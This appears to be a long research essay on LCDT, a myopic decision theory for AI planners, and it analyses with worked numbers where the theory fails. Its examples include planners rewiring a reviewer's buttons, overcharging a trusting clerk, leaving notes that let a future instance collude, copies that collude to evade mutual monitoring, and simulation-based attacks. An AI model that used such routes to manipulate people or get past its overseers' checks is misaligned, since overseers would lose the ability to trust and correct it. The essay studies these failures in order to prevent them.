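Hubinger had no objection to a planner that deletes itself. He replied that it would do so in training, where developers could see and correct it. This is a good answer for the pump, because somebody would find the false tag and remove it after one flood in a test workshop.

The operator's tag is correct, so the remedy is less obvious. A bigger penalty for open valves would not help, because the planner calculates that the valve is equally likely to be open whether the lamp is on or off. The penalty would therefore lower the value of both options equally. Removing the tag would restore the planner's incentive to manipulate the operator. The developers could instead add a penalty of 0.02 for switching off the lamp, which outweighs the gain of 0.01, but they would have to work out which actions to penalize. Shimi acknowledged in the discussion that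 LCDT is meant only to reveal bad incentives, and that he did not know how to fix them.

Holtman relies on a similar remedy for a planner whose owners can correct its reward function through a terminal. This planner judges all future results by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by blocking corrections or entering its own. But if its task is to make paperclips, it may still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman therefore puts the terminal far from the factory and keeps scrap and spare parts closer by, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get materials.

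Developers might also let the planner count a small part of its influence on the operator. If it counted one thousandth, it would count 0.1 of the loss of 100, which is enough to make it keep the lamp on. In the original report example, a planner that counted the same share of its influence on the reader would flatter the reader only if approval were worth more than about 1,430. This gives up LCDT's guarantee, but it may be reasonable if the developers know that approval will never be worth that much.

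Hubinger's reply does not cover harm that never occurs in training. Suppose the lamp matters in one decision out of 10,000. There is a 61% chance the problem never comes up in 5,000 training decisions, but it would come up about 100 times in a million decisions after deployment. The reply also offers little protection if training happens in a real workshop, where the first flood already does damage, or if nobody notices the harm at the time, as with a slow change in users' opinions.

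Tagging agents works best when the planner's task doesn't involve influencing them. Collman doubted whether developers could ever find a planner that behaved well even in training. Hubinger answered with the example of a planner that imitates HCH, whose utility through untagged paths depends only on how closely its output matches HCH's. Deleting itself would make the match worse, so the planner would not gain even slightly from doing so.

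### The burnt kite

A tag can also leave the planner with a model that contradicts itself. One commenter asked how a planner could treat a person's decision as independent of its own action if that action changes what the person can do. Collman turned this into an example in which a planner near somebody flying a kite can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The flyer can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily.

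Suppose the planner's prior probability of burning the kite is 0.1 and that, while the kite exists, the flyer is equally likely to move it left, move it right or make an angry gesture. Without a kite, the flyer can only make the gesture. Averaging over its prior, the planner expects a move to the left with probability 0.3, a move to the right with probability 0.3 and an angry gesture with probability 0.4. Under LCDT, the planner must keep these probabilities whatever it does, so if it burns the kite, it still predicts a 60% chance that the flyer will move it.

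Shimi's explanation was that the flyer already has some expectation about what the planner will do, and that nothing the planner does now can change it. Collman accepted this for a choice among fixed options, since the planner only has to assume something strange about how the flyer thinks. But whether there is a kite to fly is a fact about the world. He argued that this leaves two possibilities:

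1. The planner assumes that burning the kite does nothing. Almost any action with consequences changes what somebody can do later, so the planner would have to conclude that it influences nothing.
2. The planner's model contradicts itself. It might be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that someone is still flying it.

Hubinger accepted the second possibility and asked what harm it would do, since the contradiction doesn't affect the planner's learning and imitation doesn't depend on changing anyone's options. Shimi denied there was a contradiction, because the edited model no longer contains the information that would expose it. He agreed that no LCDT planner could both change a person's options and reach sensible conclusions about the combined result. He thought the real disagreement was whether a useful planner needs to do that.

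Holtman's view lay in between. A causal model still produces a score for every action after somebody has edited it, so the planner would not break down. It would predict that the flyer mimes, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. But he warned that the score could be nonsense, particularly if the edit applies the model's rules to situations far outside the data they came from. He regarded coherence as a matter of degree. The planners in his own paper model their own computer as running different software and leave the rest of the world unchanged, which he considered more plausible than what LCDT does. He also thought the right kind of "garbage" could be useful, because it can suppress a dangerous incentive in a planner that otherwise works fairly well.

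How much the nonsense matters depends on how someone has drawn the model. Suppose the planner gets 100 if the flyer enjoys flying the kite, and 0.01 for the warmth of a fire. One model derives enjoyment from the flyer's move alone. Another also checks that the kite exists:

Burn → Kite → Move → Enjoyment

Kite → Enjoyment (second model only)

| Model | Leave the kite, before the cut | Burn it, before the cut | Leave the kite, after the cut | Burn it, after the cut |
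|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment depends on the move | 66.67 | 0.01 | 60.00 | 60.01 |
| Enjoyment depends on the move and the kite | 66.67 | 0.01 | 60.00 | 0.01 |

The two models agree before the cut, because the flyer never moves a kite that isn't there. After the cut, the planner burns the kite under the first model and leaves it alone under the second. Collman noticed the same thing about the kite's existence. "The kite exists if the flyer could fly it" and "the kite exists if nobody burned it" are equivalent until LCDT cuts a link. Whether the planner deletes itself depends on a similar detail. Deletion looks worthwhile if it leads directly to free disk space, but appears to free nothing if its effect goes through the amount of memory the later self will use and the model treats that amount as fixed along with the later self.

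The second model runs into a known problem with measuring effects along only some causal routes. The kite's condition affects enjoyment by one route that the planner counts and another that it ignores. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that experiments cannot measure the effect along the counted routes alone when a variable lies on both kinds of route. Here, the kite would have to be burnt while the flyer decided as if it were intact. A simulation can compute the effect under further assumptions, but nobody can check the answer against a real flyer.

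### Counting an agent's options as part of the agent

Collman suggested a way to remove the contradiction. Immediately after the planner's decision, the model would have a variable for the options the flyer will have, and LCDT would treat this variable as part of the flyer. Those options would then be used to infer as much as possible about the rest of the world.

With the same prior, the flyer has all three options with probability 0.9 and can only gesticulate with probability 0.1, whatever the planner does. The kite exists exactly when the flyer has all three options, so the planner gives the kite a 90% chance of existing, even after setting fire to it. The planner's forecasts for the kite and the flyer now agree, and both models of enjoyment give 60 for either action.

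The planner still has no reason to protect the kite. If the model connects the fire's warmth directly to the decision to burn, burning is worth 60.01 and the planner burns the kite. Collman recognized that his proposal did nothing about bad side effects. He was also unsure whether the planner could still do anything useful, since it would expect most of its actions to have almost no effect.

Suppose the delivery robot has an arm and can push the door open without help. An open door gives everyone nearby the option of walking through. If the model infers whether the door is open from the options those people have, the robot calculates that pushing cannot open the door. A planner that leaves people's options outside the tag can open doors, but it makes some absurd predictions about what people will do next.

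A designer could include only some of a person's options, such as those that depend on what the person is holding. The tag would then cover the kite but not the door. But she would have to decide where each person ends and the surroundings begin, as she did with the reader's notebook. This time, a boundary that was too wide would stop the planner from doing its work.

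## Rewired buttons and a model of the user: influence that avoids a correctly tagged agent

Even if every person's decision is tagged correctly, a planner can still control the outcome by changing what the decision does. Joe Collman raised this possibility in the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Suppose somebody is about to press button A or button B, and the planner rewires the buttons so that each has the other's effect. The person presses the same button they would have pressed anyway, so the planner has not influenced the decision, but they get the result of the button they didn't choose.

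### A swap that the cut leaves in place

Suppose the reader of the planner's reports now presses a button marked "approve" or one marked "reject". The planner chooses what to write and whether to swap the wires behind the buttons:

Report → Press → Outcome → Bonus

Wiring → Press

Wiring → Outcome

Press is the reader's decision and is tagged as an agent's decision. Wiring links to Press because she might notice the swap. LCDT cuts both links into Press but leaves the path from Wiring through Outcome to Bonus, because that path contains no agent's decision.

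As before, an honest report adds 1 to the planner's score for accuracy, and approval adds 5. Swapping the wires subtracts 0.1. The reader wants to approve 20% of honest reports and 90% of flattering ones, and we assume for now that she never notices the swap. If the planner's prior is to report honestly and leave the wires alone, LCDT holds the chance that she presses "approve" fixed at 0.2.

| Option | Actual average | Value under LCDT |
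|---|---|---|
| Honest report, normal wiring | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flattering report, normal wiring | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Honest report, swapped wiring | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Flattering report, swapped wiring | 0.4 | 3.9 |

The planner writes an honest report and swaps the wires on the reader's approve and reject buttons. LCDT has removed the planner's motive to flatter the reader, but the planner still correctly calculates the value of the swap. The reader tries to reject four out of five honest reports, and the office approves all of those because her reject button now sends an approval.

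The planner gains from this swap only if it expects her to press "approve" less than 49% of the time. Collman's point was more general, because a planner could put any kind of adaptor between a person's action and its effect. If it connects both buttons to "approve", an honest report has a value of 5.9, and the planner gains from the rewiring unless she was already at least 98% likely to approve. Counting her options as part of her would not help, since she can still press either button.

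Collman concluded that the planner would have to believe it cannot affect other agents' decisions or the impact of those decisions. Including the impact makes the requirement much stricter. Refilling a printer changes what happens when somebody presses "print", so a planner that met the requirement would see no benefit in refilling it for them.

### Why the planner would not hide the swap

Shimi had not thought of this case. His first reaction was to call it "myopic defection" rather than deception, because the planner believes it can't affect what an observer does and so would reveal the swap.

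Suppose the planner can leave the new wires hanging out, with a penalty of 0.10, or tuck them behind a panel, with a penalty of 0.15. If the wires are visible, the reader notices them 90% of the time and presses whichever button now gives the outcome she wants. A planner using causal decision theory expects 2.20 from an honest report with visible wires and 4.85 with hidden ones, so it hides them. LCDT cuts the link from the wiring to the reader's choice, which changes the value of visible wires to 4.90 and leaves hidden wires at 4.85. The planner therefore leaves the wires hanging out, and developers who watch it in training will probably see them.

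Collman agreed that the planner wouldn't try to hide a swap, but pointed out that it wouldn't try to reveal one either. If the planner can swap the buttons by changing a line of software, the easiest method may also be hard to see.

He had also anticipated that developers correcting the planner would remove the tricks they noticed and leave the others. Suppose the planner finds ten such tricks in training, and the developers independently have a 90% chance of spotting each one. The chance that at least one survives is 65%. The planner has hidden nothing, but the surviving tricks are the ones that people find hardest to detect. Shimi's reply therefore supports the claim that an LCDT planner does not try to deceive its overseers, but it doesn't show that they will find everything the planner does to them.

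### Kicking where the goalkeeper will not be

The button swap depends on predicting what the reader will press, but Koen Holtman's example in the same discussion involves only prediction. A football-playing robot is so close to the goal that the human goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing the kick. Because the robot kicks better to the left, Holtman argued, the planner's prior would have it kicking left most of the time, and the goalkeeper in its model would expect this and usually dive left. The robot would then kick right. Holtman considered this a form of deception and suggested that a random prior would be safer.

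Suppose the robot scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If he dives the correct way, it scores 50% of the time on the left and 30% on the right. If he dives left with probability 0.8, the robot scores 58% of the time by kicking left and 78% by kicking right.

A reply to Holtman pointed out that the goalkeeper moves without seeing the kick, so no path leads from the robot's decision to the goalkeeper's. LCDT therefore has no link to cut, the prior plays no role, and the robot decides as it would under causal decision theory. Holtman agreed and added a correction to his comment. For the prior to matter, his example would have needed to be a repeated game in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier kicks.

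Collman also doubted that the robot would kick right. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, it would still kick left most of the time. With the numbers above, each player goes left 60% of the time. Holtman answered that he had been thinking of a planner that calculates a single best kick from a fixed forecast. That planner would learn to vary its kicks only if the game were repeated and the goalkeeper could punish a predictable kicker, and LCDT would remove that punishment from the planner's model.

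A repeated game shows which part of Holtman's claim still holds. Suppose the robot takes a practice kick worth 1 and then a kick worth 5 in the final. The goalkeeper dives left with probability 0.8 in practice. In the final, he dives left with probability 0.9 if the practice kick went left and 0.3 if it went right.

| Practice kick | Chance of scoring in practice | Best chance in the final | Total value |
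|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4.78 |
| Right | 0.78 | 0.78 | 4.68 |

Under causal decision theory, the robot kicks left in practice to mislead the goalkeeper, then kicks right in the final. LCDT cuts the link from the practice kick to the goalkeeper's later dive, so the robot takes the better kick in practice. In the final, it still kicks to the side where he is less likely to dive. LCDT therefore removes the motive to create a false expectation, but not the motive to exploit one that already exists.

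Holtman acknowledged that he usually thinks of deception as doing both. The reply was that exploiting an expectation hardly counts as deception, because it openly shows what the planner wants. That seems right for a penalty kick, but exploiting an expectation can also hurt people. Suppose a clerk pays 90% of a planner's invoices. An LCDT planner treats this percentage as fixed, so it values an invoice at 0.9 times the amount and asks for as much as the form allows. If the form has no limit, the planner may ask for a million, which somebody will notice in training. But if the form caps overcharges at 5%, the clerk may go on paying them for years.

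### Clicks predicted by a model of the user

A system can also adapt to how people respond without gaining anything from the response of the person in front of it. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, may push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's initial opinions, instead of for actual clicks:

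Initial opinions → User model → Predicted clicks

Recommendation → Predicted clicks

Recommendation → Later opinions

The recommendation may change the user's later opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the system's utility, so the system has no incentive to change them under Everitt and colleagues' criterion. Tagging Later opinions as an agent would make no difference, because LCDT would cut a link that does not affect the utility.

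Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on where the user model came from. Suppose a session consists of one recommended article, either balanced or extreme, followed by ten others. Users click on a balanced recommendation 60% of the time and on an extreme one 30% of the time. They click on each later article 40% of the time, or 90% if the extreme article changes their views.

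If developers train the model on records of past sessions, it learns how many clicks followed each kind of recommendation. If 30% of past users changed their views after the extreme article, the prediction for it is 0.3 + 10 × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 5.8 clicks. Alternatively, the developers could calculate how many clicks users would make if their opinions stayed as they were at the start. The table compares the two.

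| Users whose views change | Recommendation | Prediction learned from past sessions | Prediction with initial opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Balanced | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| None | Extreme | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 30% | Balanced | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 30% | Extreme | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Two systems that fit the same graph can recommend different articles. The system that uses the learned prediction recommends the extreme article when that article changes people's views, and the balanced one otherwise. The system that uses initial opinions always recommends the balanced article.

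The difference appears in the mechanism variables, which represent the rules that determine the ordinary variables. When the model of the user comes from past sessions, the rule for Predicted clicks depends on the rule for Later opinions. The system's policy depends on the rule for Predicted clicks, so the policy adapts to how recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as the system influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

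Talking about "incentives" can obscure the disagreement here. If the present user's opinions responded as though the article had been balanced, the prediction would still be 5.8, so the system has no control incentive over those opinions. But if past users had also been immune to the extreme article, the prediction would have been 4.3 and the system would have recommended the balanced one.

Both conclusions are correct, but the second matters more to someone worried about manipulation. The system changes the views of 30% of the users who see the extreme article, and it chose that article because similar users had changed their views before. By contrast, a system that recommends extreme articles only because people already enjoy them would keep recommending them even if nobody's views changed.

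### When the graph can be trusted

Kenton and colleagues conclude from this example that incentive analysis on the ordinary graph can be trusted only when every mechanism variable with incoming links belongs to a decision variable. In other words, only agents' policies may adapt to other rules. The recommender breaks this condition because predicted clicks is a utility node whose rule depends on how people's opinions change.

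The reason is that a game graph cannot record such a link. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for turning a game graph back into a graph with mechanism variables, but it adds links between rules only where they lead to an agent's policy. If a modeller converts the recommender's full graph into a game graph and back, the link from the rule for Later opinions to the rule for Predicted clicks disappears. The original graph comes back intact if every rule that responds to another rule belongs to a decision (the paper's Theorem 3).

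They consider the condition reasonable in many cases, given the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. But it excludes many AI systems in which developers trained the part that computes the reward. For example, a program that learns to score answers from people's ratings would have turned out differently if those people had responded differently to flattery, whereas a formula written by hand and never adjusted would be the same. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presented incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour "without knowing its implementation details". The recommender example shows that a designer needs to know at least one of those details, namely how each learned component was produced.

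*MONA* (2025) still uses the path criterion. It describes a training method in which a system optimises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action. Under the criterion, this system has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over later states or rewards. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over the later ones as well.

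This proof relies on the arrows between ordinary variables, so Kenton and colleagues' condition applies to it. Suppose the approval comes from a model that developers trained on the results of earlier projects. If misleading customers produced good results in those projects, the model will assign high approval to similar actions, and the system will learn to take them. The system would still have no control incentive over later states, but its policy would depend on how customers respond. An overseer who understands why an action would work could refuse to approve it, so the method's safety depends partly on how people decide what to approve.

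### Marking the wiring instead of the reader

A designer could deal with the buttons by marking the wiring as something the planner should leave alone. LCDT has no tag for this, because wires don't make decisions. Farquhar and colleagues' approach allows it, because the parts of the world a designer declares "delicate" need not be agents. One reason they give for declaring something delicate is that the law may forbid deliberately moving it, as with a market price. Another is that a planner might tamper with the hardware that computes its reward, or with a performance measure that another system relies on.

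If the planner treats the wiring as normal regardless of its own actions, an honest report with swapped wires is worth 1 + 5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.9, less than the 2.0 it expects without the swap, so it leaves the buttons alone. But if the designer marks only the wiring, the planner does best by flattering the reader. To prevent this, the designer also has to mark Press and hold it at the value it would have after an honest report.

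With this approach, the designer can protect a thermostat, a frozen AI reviewer or a company's stock record without deciding whether it counts as an agent. She still has to find the variables that represent what she wants to protect, which is as hard as before if the planner learned its own model.

The designer also can't rely on the adaptation test, because it can't show whether a planner ought to leave somebody's political beliefs alone. Farquhar and colleagues note that for some things, people may disagree about which values are better, or it may be unethical to rank them. The designer doesn't have to rank them, but she has to recognise which things raise this problem.

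After marking a variable, she must decide what value the planner should assume for it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

1. Simulate what would have happened if the planner had followed a trusted policy.
2. Use a rule for how the variable normally changes over time.
3. Keep the variable at its present value.

Whichever she uses, the assumed value must not depend on the planner's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

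They tried all three methods in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They marked users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the service, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. The three methods worked about equally well, with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. An older method, which regularly moves each recommender to a different group of users, at first seemed to reduce the drift in preferences but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate and so showed users the same topics more often.

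Holding a user's preferences at their present value is equivalent to Everitt and colleagues' proposal with a frozen user model. Kenton and colleagues say their critique casts doubt on some applications of incentive analysis, including Farquhar and colleagues' paper. They also cite the paper for the safer way to calculate predicted clicks, in which the system does not learn from how people's opinions changed.

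Holding a marked variable constant affects the reward calculation only if the calculation uses that variable. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, the chance of a click depends directly on the user's preferences, so holding those preferences constant removes any gain from changing them. The prediction learned from past sessions does not use Later opinions, so if the designer marks that variable and holds it constant, the extreme article still scores 5.8 and the balanced one 4.6. To remove the difference, she would have to work out which past clicks came from opinions users already had and which came from opinions they picked up from the recommendations.

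## Simulated people and copies of the planner: agents inside the computation

A model that predicts clicks can be much simpler than the person who clicks, but a planner that has to predict someone's full answer to a new question may need a model closer to the person. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* recommends the rule mainly for planners of this kind, which imitate HCH, a human who can consult simulated copies of the same arrangement. Such a planner may have agents inside its own computation that it has to adjust to do its job.

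### Why the planner should imitate HCH

An LCDT planner can't see the point of asking someone to open a door, but it can imitate without influencing anyone:

HCH's answer → Match

Planner's answer → Match

The planner gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches HCH's. HCH's answer does not depend on the planner's, so LCDT has no causal link to cut between them. If the planner assigns a probability of 3/4 to HCH answering "approve" and 1/4 to "reject", then answering "approve" has an expected reward of 0.75, so the planner gives that answer. The planner's usefulness comes from the quality of HCH's advice.

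LCDT cuts only the planner's own links to other agents. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a symmetric version that cuts the links between those agents. They rejected it because the planner would then model the people in HCH as unable to influence one another, so consulting a copy would never change anyone's answer.

HCH can contain many people. If each person asks simulated copies two questions and this goes three levels deep, one answer requires 15 people. With three questions each and four levels, it requires 121. Koen Holtman warned that the recursion might amplify flaws in the model of a human. If each simulated person has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the answer, the planner is wrong 14% of the time with 15 people and 70% of the time with 121. Joe Collman thought that uncertainty might accumulate instead of errors, as long as the model wasn't overconfident.

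The planner would also reproduce any dishonesty in HCH. Shimi, who was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would be honest, distinguished the simulator from what it simulates. The simulator has no motive to deceive, but if HCH would give a deceptive answer, a faithful simulator would give the same one.

### Adjusting a simulated person

In one of the post's test problems, the planner can rewrite its own model of HCH before it answers, and it earns 1 if its answer matches that model's. Under causal decision theory, it makes the model always output "approve", which raises its expected reward from 0.75 to 1. LCDT cuts the links from this choice to the simulated people, so the planner expects no gain from rewriting them.

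Collman objected that the same cut blocks useful adjustments. Suppose a detailed simulation gives HCH's true answer 90% of the time and a rough simulation gives it 60% of the time, and the detailed one carries a penalty of 0.05 for extra computing. The detailed simulation is still better by 0.25. But if the people in the simulation are tagged, the planner calculates that the level of detail makes no difference to what they say, so it uses the rough simulation to avoid the penalty.

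An adjustment can also act partly through the simulated people and partly through ordinary code. The planner might then be 99% sure of a result by one route while assuming a 50% chance of it by the other, an inconsistency like the one in the burnt kite example. Shimi noticed that one way to make an LCDT planner improve its model of an agent is to score the improvement by a measure that doesn't depend on what the agent does. Somebody would have to find such a measure that also tracks accuracy. Giving points for finer detail, for instance, would reward detail even where it didn't help.

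### The same answers and the same label

Leaving the simulation untagged would let the planner adjust it sensibly, but Collman argued that the same test could then leave a real person untagged and open to manipulation. If a simulation gives the same outputs as a person for every input in some set, a test based on behaviour over that set must tag both or neither. The fact that no single part of the simulation is an agent doesn't distinguish it from a person, because the same is true of a person described as parts.

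Hubinger replied that the difficulty arises only when the planner runs agents internally. A planner can aim to imitate an agent without running one, and LCDT would make it search for non-agentic ways to compute the answers. He thought this might well be safer, but acknowledged that it might be impossible to do efficiently. He saw the underlying problem as the planner's need to divide its own decision into separate computations and identify which ones to tag.

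The reply works best for narrow tasks, as Collman accepted. If the planner only has to reproduce a reader's verdicts on 100 old reports, a stored list of verdicts is enough. The list would stay the same if approved reports started going straight to customers, so it is not an agent by the adaptation test. But if the planner has to predict how the reader would judge new reports after learning of that change, the simulation must become stricter when she does. The more changes in consequences a simulation has to handle correctly, the closer it comes to passing the test itself. HCH is supposed to answer questions nobody has asked before, so a stored list won't be enough.

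A designer could escape Collman's dilemma by giving up tests based on behaviour alone. The reader's tag is there to protect her, and changing the settings of a simulation does nothing to her, so the designer could tag people in the office and exempt everything that runs on the planner's processor. But the planner could then once again rewrite its model of HCH to get an easy match. The exemption would also remove the tag from the planner's own later decisions, which run on the same processor. And a simulation may not stay cut off from the outside world. Holtman asked whether simulated humans might realise where they were and seek revenge on whoever put them there.

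### Agents that appear as side effects

Collman accepted that an LCDT planner would not aim to create an agent, but pointed out that it might create one by accident. An adjustment that usually improves a useful piece of code might occasionally turn the code into an agent.

Suppose an adjustment improves the planner's score by 0.3 but has a 10% chance of producing an agent whose decisions lower it by 100. The expected change in score is 0.3 − 10 = −9.7. If the model has a tagged variable for what such an agent would do, LCDT treats the expected loss as the same whether or not the planner makes the adjustment, so the planner makes it to gain 0.3. If the variable has no tag, the planner avoids creating this agent, but would deliberately create one whose decisions were useful. Collman concluded that a planner completely indifferent to influencing something seems unable to reliably avoid creating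 it.

He tentatively suggested a hierarchy in which each planner has a level. At the moment of decision, a planner of level n cuts its links to every agent except LCDT planners of a higher level. Suppose a level-1 planner gives instructions to a level-2 helper, which writes to the reader:

Instructions → Helper's report → Reader's verdict

The level-1 planner can count on the helper to follow instructions, but it gains nothing by ordering flattery, because LCDT cuts the last link on the path to the reader. The helper cuts its own links to both the reader and the level-1 planner, so it has no motive to mislead either.

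This is stricter than another variant in the post, which cuts links only after a path has passed through one other decision. A planner using that variant changes its own decision rule in every test problem that allows it, except simple imitation, and fails on purpose in the repeated imitation game. The hierarchy would permit influence only over planners that follow LCDT themselves, so somebody would have to check that a "level-2 helper" follows it. A simulated human is not an LCDT planner at any level, so the hierarchy would not help the planner adjust its simulation of HCH. Collman doubted that the hierarchy would work and said it left the problem of accidental agents unsolved.

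### The future self as memory and logic gates

LCDT also cuts the planner's links to its own later decisions. The commenter who imagined a planner manipulating "biological neural nets" gave a parallel example, in which the planner accepts that it can't influence its future self but notices that changing a few logic gates in a processor would bring about what it wants.

In *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026), Arun describes a scheme in which this could matter. Some AI systems may care only about rewards they receive soon, and so make little effort on forecasts that take months to check. Arun proposes asking such a system to predict its own next forecast. For an election in November, developers would score the August forecast against September's, September's against October's, and October's against the result. The system might collude with its later instances to make rewards easier to get,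 though Arun is unsure how serious this risk is.

Suppose the August and September forecasts agree 70% of the time, and agreement is worth 1. The August system can raise agreement to 95% by leaving a note in its memory with instructions for what the September system should forecast, but it loses 0.01 by doing so.

| How the model represents the September system | Leave no note | Leave a note | Choice |
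|---|---|---|---|
| One tagged decision | 0.70 | 0.69 | no note |
| Untagged memory and logic gates | 0.70 | 0.94 | note |

The tag removes the motive to collude, but also the motive to leave an honest note, such as a half-finished calculation. Another commenter worried about this kind of loss because capable reasoning usually takes several steps, each relying on earlier ones.

The planner can still cooperate with its later self if it already expects, based on its prior, that the later self will do its part. Shimi and Hubinger use the example of a paperclip factory. Suppose starting the factory costs 1, a finished factory is worth 10, and the planner expects its later self to finish the job with probability p. Starting is worthwhile if p is above 0.1, and LCDT allows it because the half-built factory affects the outcome without changing anyone's decision. If the planner's prior is that it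 will do nothing after this moment, it never starts the factory, but it also never gathers information for later use. If its prior is that it will go on deciding as it does now, it makes long-term plans again. Shimi did not know how to choose between such priors.

### A predictor that runs a copy

An AI system can meet copies of itself more easily than a person can, because anyone with its code or weights can duplicate it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs with mechanism variables to compare what different decision theories recommend in such cases.

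Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. The predictor might work by running a copy of the player.

Policy → Action → Money

Policy → Prediction rule → Prediction → Money

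No arrow connects Action and Prediction. Under causal decision theory, the player intervenes on Action, which separates it from Policy, so the content of the opaque box stays the same and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The same holds under LCDT, because the prediction comes before the action and there is no link from Action to Prediction to cut. Players who take both boxes average $11,000, compared with $990,000 for those who take only the opaque box.

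A player that chooses a policy instead of an action takes one box, because Policy also affects the money through the prediction. Cutting the links that leave Action would not change this. LCDT, as Shimi and Hubinger define it, does not stop a planner that reasons about policies from influencing the outcome through its copy.

An office that tests a copy before deploying the planner is also a predictor. If the planner chooses single actions and knows the test is over, it has no reason to behave well for the sake of the test, because its copy has already produced the result. If it can't tell whether it is the copy, its action might determine the result.

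### A thousand copies and a simple reward function

A commenter on the LCDT post, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, described an attack that exploits this uncertainty. An attacker simulates 1,000 copies of an LCDT planner and rewards them for an action the attacker wants the real planner to take. A very simple function checks the action and gives the reward. The function is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the link to it in place.

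Suppose an honest report is worth 1 to the real planner and a flattering one 0, while in the simulations these values are reversed. If the planner knows about the attack and considers itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 planners, the expected value of honesty is about 0.001 and that of flattery about 0.999. So it flatters the real reader, even though her decision has a tag.

If the planner thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone is running these simulations, its choice depends on its anthropic beliefs, meaning its assumptions about how likely it is to be one observer rather than another. It might keep the chance of an attack at 1% and then consider which copy it would be. In that case it considers itself simulated with probability of about 1% and writes an honest report. Or it might give more weight to possibilities that contain more copies of itself. Since the expected number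 of simulated copies is 10 and there is one real planner, it then considers itself simulated with probability 10/11 and flatters. Even on the first, more cautious assumption, it flatters if the reward in the simulations is more than about 99.

An attacker who rewarded cooperation could also keep a planner with bad goals from revealing them in training.

The attack assumes that the planner values rewards given inside a simulation. Arun suggests that tying a system's concept of "reward" to human oversight would help, but expects this to be hard to arrange. A related risk in Arun's scheme is that a forecaster may give the answers that AI systems in control of its future rewards would want, even on questions that resolve before those systems take control. Training might remove this habit because such answers lose reward at the time, but it might not be thorough enough.

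*Open Problems in Myopia* describes a similar effect without an attacker. An agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1, or press another that reduces its reward by 1 and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode should press the first button, but it may be a simulation that its past self is running. This uncertainty can lead an agent with short-sighted motives to take far-sighted actions.

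Tagging the attacker's reward function would work, because the planner would then treat the simulated reward as fixed. But the designer can't list the programs on a stranger's computer, and tagging every reward function would leave the planner with no incentive to do its task. The commenter suggested giving the planner better priors or a different decision theory.

### Two copies that check each other

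Developers might use two copies of a planner to monitor each other. Suppose each copy has broken a rule and decides whether to report the other or keep quiet, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the planner's payoffs, and the copy's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Copy reports | Copy keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reports | 1 | 4 |
| Planner keeps quiet | 0 | 3 |

Reporting is better by 1 whatever the copy does. An LCDT planner therefore reports, as the developers hope. MacDermott and colleagues warn that some decision theories would let such systems collude. They give two ways to draw the graph. In a physical model, the shared code is a common cause of both policies, and changing one system's policy leaves the other's alone. In what they call a logical model, changing the planner's policy means changing what the code does everywhere, so the copy's policy changes too:

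Planner's policy → Copy's policy → Copy's action

A planner that chooses its policy in the logical model keeps quiet, because it gets 3 if it and its copy both keep quiet and 1 if both report. Cutting links between the two actions makes no difference, because there are none. A designer could extend LCDT to start from the planner's policy and cut the link into the copy's action. The copy's chance of keeping quiet would then be fixed, and reporting would again be better by 1. But the extended rule works only if the copy's action is tagged as an agent's.

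Whether the adaptation test classifies the copy's action as a decision depends on how the copy gets its policy and which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the planner and the copy each work out their own policy from what they know about the payoffs. The experimenter holds the planner's policy fixed and changes the copy's payoffs so that keeping quiet is better for the copy. The copy switches to keeping quiet. It would not switch if its action had no effect on its payoff, so the test classifies its action as a decision.

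Suppose the developers overwrite the copy's weights with the planner's every night. If the experimenter holds the planner's policy fixed, changing the payoffs does not change the copy's policy. The copy's policy responds to the planner's, but it would respond even if the copy's action affected nothing. The link between the two policies is therefore not terminal, so the copy's action is a chance node, and the extended rule leaves the planner free to collude.

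If the model leaves the planner out, the copy's policy appears to respond directly to the payoffs. The label on the copy's action then depends on how the experimenter disconnects that action. If disconnecting it also makes the planner's hidden action irrelevant to the payoffs, both policies stop adapting and the copy's action is labelled a decision. If the planner's action still affects the payoffs, the copy's policy keeps changing with the planner's, and the copy's action is labelled a chance node.

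If the modeller also includes the code as an ordinary variable that points to both policies, Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 stops with an error. If the code points to the two actions instead, each action follows the fixed rule "run this code", and both actions are chance nodes. The code becomes a decision if training adapts it to the payoffs.

| What the model contains | Planner's action | Copy's action |
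|---|---|---|
| Two policies that adapt separately | decision | decision |
| Two policies, with the copy's overwritten by the planner's | decision | chance |
| Only the copy, overwritten by the planner | – | decision or chance |
| Code that determines both actions | chance | chance |
| One variable for both actions | decision (shared) | decision (shared) |

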